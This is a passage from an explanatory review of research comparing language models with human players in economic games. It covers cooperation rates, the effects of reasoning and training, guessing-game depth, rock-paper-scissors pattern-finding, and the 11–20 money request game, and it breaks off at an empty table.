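In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Several of the models were new in early 2026. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompts used neutral letters for the options and stated the number of rounds.

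Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger models played only the fixed programs, once per condition, because they cost far more to run. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the ten games.

| Developer | Played fixed programs only | Also played other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0% | Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; with thinking: 39.3% |
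| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; with thinking: 26.5%; 2.0 Flash: 8.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.4: 48.4%; GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Others | | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4%; Ministral 14B: 37.5%; DeepSeek R1: 36.6%; DeepSeek V3: 31.0%; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% |

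Affonso compares these rates with a human average of 37%, which 14 of the 25 models exceed. The human figure comes from one-shot dilemmas, and people play ten-round games differently, so the count is weak evidence that models are kinder. The spread between models is better evidence, because their rates would not range from 1.5% to 71.5% in the same games if kindness were a general property of language models.

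Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four large models fall within 2.5 points of one another, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso also describes a steady decline in cooperation at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google. The small models fit this description, with OpenAI's Mini models falling from 50% to 6% and Google's Flash models rising from 8% to 57%. But the larger models did not, as GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

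The two halves of the table are also hard to compare because most models cooperate far more often after their opponent has cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after a cooperative move and 5.1% after a defection. Its opponents had cooperated in about half of the preceding rounds, and Opus 4.6's opponents in 72%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%. That would close nearly half of the gap between the two models, though Opus's opponents presumably cooperated more because Opus did.

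Opus 4.6 was not indulgent either. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after a cooperative move and 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. The final round is a better test of kindness, because nobody can reward or punish a player afterwards. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56% to 59%, and Sonnet 4.5 in 32%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and final round, so it seems to have cooperated earlier to build a reputation. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have applied backward induction.

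### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Two 2025 studies found that such models cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a one-shot public goods game with the same rate of return as MobLab's, but each of the four players had to either keep or contribute all 100 points.

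GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. These are changes within a single model, so differences in training can't explain them. However, the steps themselves may have biased its choices. GPT-4o had written them, and in the example Li and Shirado give, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

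They then compared models from four companies, with and without built-in reasoning, again with 100 trials per game. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator, average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
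| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Reasoning reduced giving in every row, but by very different amounts. With its thinking mode on, Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning, although it gave away nearly half its points as a dictator. As dictators, reasoning models gave about as much as people or more. Their average gifts ranged from 28% to 42%, and Engel's average for people is 28%.

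The loss of cooperation also made groups poorer. When Li and Shirado ran the public goods game for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. Li and Shirado compare the effect of reasoning to Rand and colleagues' finding that people who decide quickly contribute more than people who take their time. Psychologists still dispute how to interpret that finding.

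In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. A member could spend one token to reward another player with one token or to punish them by removing three. In the human baseline, an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

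Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, slightly more than people did. The other eight model versions, including GPT-4o, contributed less than people. The three without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9 tokens, and the reasoning models contributed even less, between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting). However, the o3-mini results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

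Models were gentler than people in their use of rewards and punishments. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether models that behave this way understand deterrence.

Results from later models give less reason to think that reasoning itself makes a model selfish. In Affonso's study, thinking made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and little to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3. The effect of reasoning on cooperation probably depends on how the developer trained the model to reason.

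### Whether helpfulness training is the cause

Several researchers have suggested that training makes models generous, mostly without testing the idea. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes an "altruistic mode" in which models give away more than half the money in the ultimatum game, and suggests that excessive training for helpfulness and politeness causes it. But the same model can make selfish offers in other situations, which a general habit of helpfulness would not explain. Li and Shirado likewise suppose that human feedback during training favours cooperative answers. Polachek and colleagues point instead to the text that models learn from, much of which approves of fairness.

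A direct test compares a model before and after helpfulness training. Developers first make a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They then train it on example answers, and usually train it further to produce answers that people prefer or that score well. If this later training made the model kinder, the base model should cooperate less than the finished chatbot.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in Llama-3-8B, where later training restrained a cooperative tendency that was already present. The study used the logit lens, a technique that reads off the answer a model is leaning towards at each successive layer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base model's leaning towards cooperation reached about 0.99 and stayed there, while the finished chatbot moved back towards defection in its last layer. This evidence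 comes from one small model and one game.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison for seven families of small open models. It tested each family at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games with one another for 200 rounds, and saw either the last two or the last forty rounds.

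With forty rounds of history visible, the trained models cooperated less than the base models in all six games with two options. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay to give something to two others. At the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, base models cooperated 54% of the time, models trained on example answers 16%, and fully trained models 12%. In the public goods game, the corresponding rates were 60%, 43% and 42%. Most of the drop came with the first stage of training, on example answers. A longer history lowered cooperation by about 8 points in models trained on example answers, about 11 in fully trained models, and only about 1 in base models.

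These results count against the simple account that training for helpfulness adds kindness to a neutral model, but they do not show that base models are kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time at all four payoff levels, even as the total benefit to others fell from 2.4 times the giver's cost to 1.1 times. A player choosing at random would cooperate about as often, so training may have taught the models to respond to the payoffs instead of making them less kind. The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus, was an exception. The trained models claimed more than the base models, and both players do better when both claim high amounts.

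Liu and colleagues studied small models in long games, whereas most of the evidence for kindness comes from large commercial chatbots making a single decision. Training could still explain why different companies' models differ. Affonso found that Anthropic's models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other models do when explaining their choices, and he attributes this to the company training them on a written set of principles. But he compared only finished models, and concedes that he cannot establish the cause from his data.

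### Models in general, one company or one period

Many models are stingy, so kindness is not a general property of language models. The same model can also look kind in one study and selfish in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's dilemmas but about 8% of the time in Affonso's games. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than people in Guzman Piedrahita's experiment, yet was among the least cooperative models in Affonso's. Li and Shirado had models make one decision and described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso had them play ten rounds and choose between letters with payoffs attached. Either difference could explain much of the gap in Gemini's results.

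Some models newer than the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were also kinder than people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, matched their prompts to established human experiments and tested open-source models with either a fixed partner or a new one each round. With changing partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. A selfish player would have had little reason to cooperate this often, because a good reputation is worth little when the partner keeps changing. OpenAI's models have not simply become less kind over time either. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but GPT-5.1 made the most generous offers in the rupee experiment.

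The evidence that models differ by company is better, and it comes mainly from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated in Xie's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned, and most of the larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated in more than half of final rounds. But these models seem to show more a tendency to cooperate than general generosity, since Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20% in the rupee experiment, almost exactly what the villagers offered.

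## The case that models are better strategists than people

A generous player can still be a good strategist, because strategy concerns how well players pursue their goals, including generous ones. Researchers who call models better strategists than people may mean that models play closer to the Nash equilibrium, win more often against actual opponents, or predict people's choices more accurately. A player can do one of these well and the others badly.

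### The guessing game

In the guessing game, the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists also call it the beauty contest, after a comparison John Maynard Keynes made in 1936. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes Keynes, who likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and win if they match the average choice. To win, a reader should pick the faces that others will pick, while the others try to do the same.

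A player can find the equilibrium by ruling out numbers from the top. The average can't exceed 100, so two-thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and naming a higher number makes no sense. If nobody does, the winning number can't exceed 44.4. If nobody names more than 44.4, it can't exceed 29.6, and so on until only zero remains. Level-k players instead start from 50 and take two-thirds a limited number of times, which gives 33.3, then 22.2, then 14.8, depending on how many steps they take.

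People usually stop after a step or two of reasoning. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment named 36.7 on average. None named zero, and only 6% named a number below 10.

Zero would have been a poor guess against those players. If 17 students average 36.7 and an eighteenth player names zero, the average of all 18 guesses is 34.7 and the winning number is 23.1. Any guess from 1 to 46 is closer to that number than zero, the equilibrium guess. The eighteenth player's best guess would have been 24, which is close to level 2. Zero becomes a better guess when people repeat the game and see the results, because their guesses then fall from round to round.

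### Models in the guessing game

Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 16 versions of the game from five studies of people. They collected 50 answers per model for each version, with no feedback between answers. The prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference. The table gives the average guesses for the six versions with a published human average.

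| Opponents and target | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 players, students, half the average | 27.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 18 players, students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 18 players, economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| 18 players, conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
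| 2 players, economics students, two-thirds | 35.6 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| 2 players, conference audience, two-thirds | 21.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 13.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The models guessed significantly lower than people in 27 of the 30 comparisons. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models play in a more sophisticated way than the original subjects did, which is true if sophistication means guessing close to equilibrium. By that standard, Llama 4 Maverick is easily the best of the five. But in Nagel's two-thirds game, Llama's average of 2.8 was further than the students' average from the best guess, which was about 24. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the closest, at 22. Against the game theory audience, the best guess would have been about 12, and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest.

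These calculations compare only averages. The models never played against real opponents, and the prompt did not mention a prize. People may also guess differently when they know they face a model, which *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) tests in a paid laboratory experiment.

Every model guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against people who score well on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone checks an intuitive but wrong answer. With a target of two-thirds of the average guess, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.4 against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers. Alekseenko and colleagues treat this as adaptation to the opponents. However, the prompt described the models as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as their opponents, so a model merely imitating a low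 scorer would also have raised its guess.

In the two-player game, all five models missed the simple solution of guessing zero. The lower guess always wins, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to it than to the higher one. If the guesses are 20 and 40, for example, the average is 30 and two-thirds of that is 20. Zero therefore can't lose to any opponent, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. Most people miss it too, with only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of a conference audience choosing zero.

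Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the 500 explanations that the models gave in this game, and it found none that made the argument. Llama 4 Maverick guessed zero or close to it nearly every time against the conference audience, but averaged 18.7 against students. Raising its guess was reasonable with 18 players. With two players, a higher guess could only reduce its chance of winning, so the model seems to have reused its approach from the larger game.

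The models' guesses also changed with the wording. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for Nagel's two-thirds game, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, most of the way to the human figure, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. Most of the broad patterns remained, including lower guesses against more sophisticated opponents.

Not all models guess lower than people. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes in the same game. The model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) guessed 53.0 on average, the one with 70 billion guessed 34.1, and the one with 405 billion guessed 17.7. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that, contrary to the main result, agents reasoned at level 0 to 1, less deeply than human subjects. Other researchers have found shallow reasoning by models in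 the related 11–20 money request game.

### Winning against recorded players, and predicting them

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models play the guessing game against the recorded guesses of MobLab players. The models saw the group average from each earlier round and tried to guess two-thirds of the next round's average. In a separate task, the researchers asked the models for a first-round guess, with no history, and measured how far the models' guesses as a whole were from people's. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both from July 2026.

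| Model | Distance of first guesses from people's | Sessions won against people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 22.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.5 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 | 8% |

Judging by the distances, some of the newest models seem to play the equilibrium, which is zero. A model that always names zero has a distance equal to the average human guess. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both have a distance of 35.5, so both probably named zero every time, against students who averaged 35.5. That average would be close to the one for Nagel's students.

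The three models whose guesses were furthest from people's also won least often. GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4. The two columns come from different tasks, so the equilibrium guesses may not have caused the losses, but a model that plays as if everyone will reason all the way to the equilibrium would do badly in both tasks.

Huang and colleagues consider a 17% win rate weak, but that depends on the size of the group. An average player wins about 20% of the time in a group of five and about 10% in a group of ten. The win rates can therefore be used to rank the models, but not to determine whether they beat people.

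Huang and colleagues also found that models describe how people play much better than they imitate it. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the first round of MobLab's games itself, its choices were an average distance of 24.9 from people's across nine roles. When the researchers asked it to state how a whole population would choose, the distance fell to 6.5. The same change reduced the distance from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5. A model that names zero may therefore be able to describe fairly well how people guess, but not use that information when it plays.

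Individuals are harder to predict than populations. Huang and colleagues gave the models one person's earlier guesses and results and asked them to predict that person's next guess. All 14 general-purpose models were off by an average of 10.6 to 11.7 points. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, was off by 11.4 and Claude Opus 5 by 11.2, so more capable models had almost no advantage.

### Reasoning towards the theory

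*Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) describes a similar move towards equilibrium in the ultimatum game. The researchers simulated the game with several agents, used prompting methods to improve the agents' reasoning, and compared the results with a real experiment. As the agents reasoned better, their results moved towards the theoretical solution rather than towards what people had done.

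Two agents who both reason this way can settle on a tiny offer, but people would often reject it and leave the proposer with nothing. Better reasoning in this sense makes a model better at game theory, but it may make the model worse at bargaining and makes it a worse stand-in for human subjects. The finding concerns 2024 models prompted to reason, but the models with built-in reasoning that Li and Shirado tested also moved towards the selfish prediction in public goods games.

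A guess near the equilibrium may not come from reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of model from the older, open Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's guesses in the two-thirds game clustered at one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning.

Teo argues that larger models reason more deeply, but the evidence from this game is thin. Among four of the six models, guesses fell steadily with model size, a pattern Teo reports as statistically significant (p = 0.042). That p-value is the one-in-24 chance that four randomly ordered numbers fall in a given order, and it leaves out the two models that did not fit.

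The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, well above the human average. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps of reasoning from the top of the scale instead of the middle.

The other was the 3-billion-parameter model, whose answers depended on how much Teo had compressed it. The version that stored each parameter in four bits averaged 0.91, the eight-bit version 44.51 and the sixteen-bit version 39.16. A researcher who tested only the four-bit version might have concluded that the model reasoned almost all the way to the equilibrium. Heavier compression is very unlikely to make a model think further ahead, so a low guess is weak evidence of strategic depth unless other tests support it.

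Teo also had the models play a ten-round public goods game and compared them with people in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, which is consistent with theory, but it mostly kept contributing in a round it knew was the last.

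Teo concludes from this that the models are static level-k players, meaning that each one recognises the type of game, retrieves a way of playing that it learned in training, and keeps to it whatever the other players do. People, by contrast, revise their expectations as the game goes on. This account fits these small models, but Teo acknowledges that larger ones may differ, since some models in Affonso's study defected in the final round. Rock-paper-scissors experiments test more directly whether larger models revise their expectations.

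### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. A player who does this wins a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. To win more than that consistently, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared models with people on this skill in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026). The human data came from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul in which 411 people played 300-round games against computer programs, or bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

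The researchers used 15 bots of varying complexity. Some followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the bot's own previous move or the opponent's. A player who worked out the rule could win about nine rounds in ten. Other bots adapted by looking for patterns in the player's moves and playing whatever would beat the move they predicted. A player could exploit these bots too, but only by working out what they were predicting.

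Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They kept the original payoffs and based the prompts on the instructions that people had received. Each model played 20 games against every bot and made 90,000 choices in total.

Against the fixed-rule bots, both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, but less often than a player who knew the bots' rules would have. People and models all won far more than a third of rounds against the simpler bots, and none did much better than chance against the most complex one. The largest differences came against the two next most complex bots, where the three stronger models did better than chance and people did not.

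The stronger models also learned faster than people, coming close to the best possible win rate sooner. People eventually reached a similar rate, so much of the models' lead came from earlier rounds. GPT OSS 120B played worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not interpret the growing record of past rounds.

That record may also explain some of the stronger models' speed, since people had to remember the earlier rounds. The comparison therefore tests both how well players find a pattern and how well they remember the evidence for it.

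### Programs that predict each player

To explain the difference in win rates, Wang and colleagues searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Flash) repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. The search began with a program that gave each move a one-third chance. Programs scored well if they were simple and predicted games other than those used to fit them. For each player, Wang and colleagues then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

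The evolved programs predicted every player's moves better than a behavioral game theory model did, and at least about as well as a neural network did. Researchers can also read the programs.

The programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 have two main parts. One is a table of how well each move has paid off after each combination of the two players' previous moves. The other is a record of the opponent's behavior, used to predict the next move. The players differ mainly in this record. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move has followed each of the opponent's previous moves, which takes nine numbers, and the program for GPT-5.1 uses 27.

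Suppose a bot cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so the three-number record, which counts each move, is useless against it. The nine-number record, which counts each pair of consecutive moves, soon shows that paper follows rock, so the player should play scissors after the bot plays rock.

The program for people could still learn to beat this bot through its table of payoffs, because scissors would keep winning after the bot had played rock. But it would first have to try scissors in that situation. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also uses what the other moves would have earned, so it can learn more from each round. This fits the finding that people reached a similar win rate later.

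However, the models did not reason any further than people by the level-k measure. None of the programs accounts for an opponent who is also trying to predict the player, so Wang and colleagues classify all the players as level 1. This is consistent with the lower win rates against most of the adaptive bots, which do predict the player's moves. The stronger models beat people by keeping a more detailed record of the opponent, without also reasoning about what the opponent expects.

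The results also suggest that Teo's account does not describe models in general. A static player would not win more often as it saw more of its opponent's moves, but the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 clearly did.

The program for people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's players almost as well as their own. These models therefore seem to play similarly, although they come from two companies, and they play differently from people.

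Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses, because a program may predict a player's moves without working as the player does. The program for people describes average play, and they think expert players would probably track opponents in more detail. The study also covers only one game, which rewards close attention to hundreds of similar rounds. All the authors worked for Google during the study, and Google makes two of the four models and the system that wrote the programs. GPT-5.1, a competitor's model, succeeded too, which makes it less likely that this conflict of interest produced the main result.

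An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), came to the opposite conclusion. Fan and colleagues had OpenAI's models play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against bots. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 picked up some patterns but still did worse than people. Fan and colleagues were pessimistic about models in any game that requires more complex beliefs about an opponent.

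The two studies used different bots and games of different lengths, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. But the shorter game probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the newer models' advantage over people came early. The finding about GPT-4 was correct, but within about two years it was no longer true of the leading models.

### A tournament that people won

The leading models of 2025 did worse in a game with no past rounds to learn from. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports on tournaments of Colonel Blotto in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No single division is an equilibrium, because an opponent who knew it could always beat it. A good entry therefore depends on what the other players are likely to submit.

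In the third tournament, 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 models all played one another. The people's strategies won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models' won 4.37. The top ten strategies all came from people.

The models submitted a nearly equal split, with about 11 trips to each state, in 27% of their strategies, compared with 7% of people's. An opponent can beat an equal split by giving up one state and adding a trip to each of the others, then beat that strategy by giving up a second state, and so on. Nearly half of the people concentrated on five states, the smallest number that wins a match. The most successful of them also sent a few trips to each of the other four, which could win a state that the opponent had abandoned.

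Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperform models, but this depends on which models are included. The 26 models include some very small ones, such as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Going by the published scores, the models averaged about 175 match wins out of a possible 413, and the people averaged about 238. Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and OpenAI's o3 (268) all averaged well above the average person, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 178.

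The human top ten is also less decisive than it looks, because 207 people each submitted their own idea and some were likely to come up with an exceptional one, while most models supplied only eight to ten strategies. The researchers recruited the human volunteers through YouTube and social networks, and more than half came from mathematics, science or computing. The best human strategy won 357 matches, and the lowest score in the top ten was 340. All nine of Gemini 2.5 Pro's strategies finished outside the top ten.

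## The case that answers track wording and recall

Calling a model human-like, kind or strategic assumes that it has a way of playing that carries over to other games. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. A model's choice may depend on details of the prompt that don't change the game, such as the language of the instructions. The model may also be relying on memory, if its training text contained the game, its solution or its published results. In either case, a model that matches people in the dictator game could still play very differently from them in a game that few people have written about.

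### The 11–20 money request game

Sceptics therefore need a game that is easy to understand, comes with human data and is not too famous. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) introduced one in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

The game measures level-k reasoning unusually cleanly. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17.

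No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, and the best reply to 11 is 20. In equilibrium, players therefore have to choose at random. Every request they use must pay the same on average, because otherwise they would drop the ones that pay less.

A request for 20 always pays 20, since nobody can ask for 21. Players must sometimes make this request. If they never did, a request for 19 could not earn the bonus and would pay less than 20, so nobody would ask for 19 either, and the same argument would rule out every lower number. Every request that players make must therefore pay 20 on average.

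The probabilities follow from this condition. A request for 19 pays an average of 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20. This equals 20 only if that probability is 5%. A request for 18 is two shekels short of 20, so the other player must ask for 19 with a probability of 10%. In the same way, the probability is 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. These add up to 75%, which leaves 25% for 15. A request for 14 would then pay 14 plus a quarter of 20, or 19 on average, so nobody makes it.

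Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 a little more attractive but doesn't change the equilibrium. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so a player who goes below 20 gives up nothing more by going lower still. The table gives the percentage of players making each request.

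| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, basic and cycle | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 108 students, basic | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 72 students, cycle | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equilibrium, costless | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 53 students, costless | 15 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

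In the basic game, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Their written explanations mostly fit the level-k account. Nearly all who chose these numbers described reasoning step by step from 20, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

### Eight models and 108 students

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the game: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The final version (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Between February and April 2024, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions with each model at a temperature of 0.5, and a temperature of 1 gave about the same results.

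GPT-4's requests were all for 19. Claude 3 Opus's were nearly all for 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet's were nearly all for 20. In level-k terms, these requests correspond to level 0 or 1, while the most common human choice was level 3. But GPT-3.5's requests covered every level and varied more than people's.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each model's answers were from the students' with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and, on the scale they used, 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. The eight models scored between 0.39 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.56 (Claude 3 Sonnet), and all differed significantly from the students. Larger models were not closer to people. GPT-4 was further away than GPT-3.5, as was the larger Llama of each generation than the smaller one.

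Part of this distance comes from the models' lack of variety. A model that always answers 19 scores 0.50 regardless of how it reasons, and one that always gave the students' most common answer, 17, would still score 0.33. But the models' typical answer also differed from the students', which lack of variety can't explain.

Requesting 19 was not particularly clever either. Against the 108 students, it would have earned 20.2 shekels on average, barely more than the guaranteed 20, while requesting 17 would have earned 23. GPT-4 neither resembled these players nor did well against them, so the game is evidence against both readings.

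The students may also have been unusually good at the game. Gao and colleagues collected answers from 143 people in the United States, who generally reasoned less deeply than the students, though their answers varied about as much. The models did not match this group either, even when the prompt described each participant's age, income, education and other characteristics.

### Changing the rules, the language and the role

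A model might fail to match the human distribution of answers but still react to changes in the rules as people do. Among students, the share asking for 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless one.

GPT-4 answered 19 in all three versions, and Claude 3 Opus's answers barely changed. In the cycle version, GPT-3.5's answers moved towards 12, which would be level 8 if they came from reasoning. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers moved from 20 towards 19, so its apparent depth of reasoning increased, whereas people's fell.

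Gao and colleagues misdescribe the human data when they say that people's answers did not change significantly in the costless version, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed a great deal. The share of students at levels 0 to 3 stayed about the same, but Arad and Rubinstein found that the mix of levels 1 to 3 changed significantly, with far more students at level 1. Both models also moved towards 19, as people did, but overshot the human shift. GPT-3.5 chose 19 in every session and Claude 3 Sonnet in nearly every one.

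Gao and colleagues next kept the rules fixed and changed the prompt. They translated it into three other languages and, in separate runs, told the model it was a rational player or a human player. The table gives the average request.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
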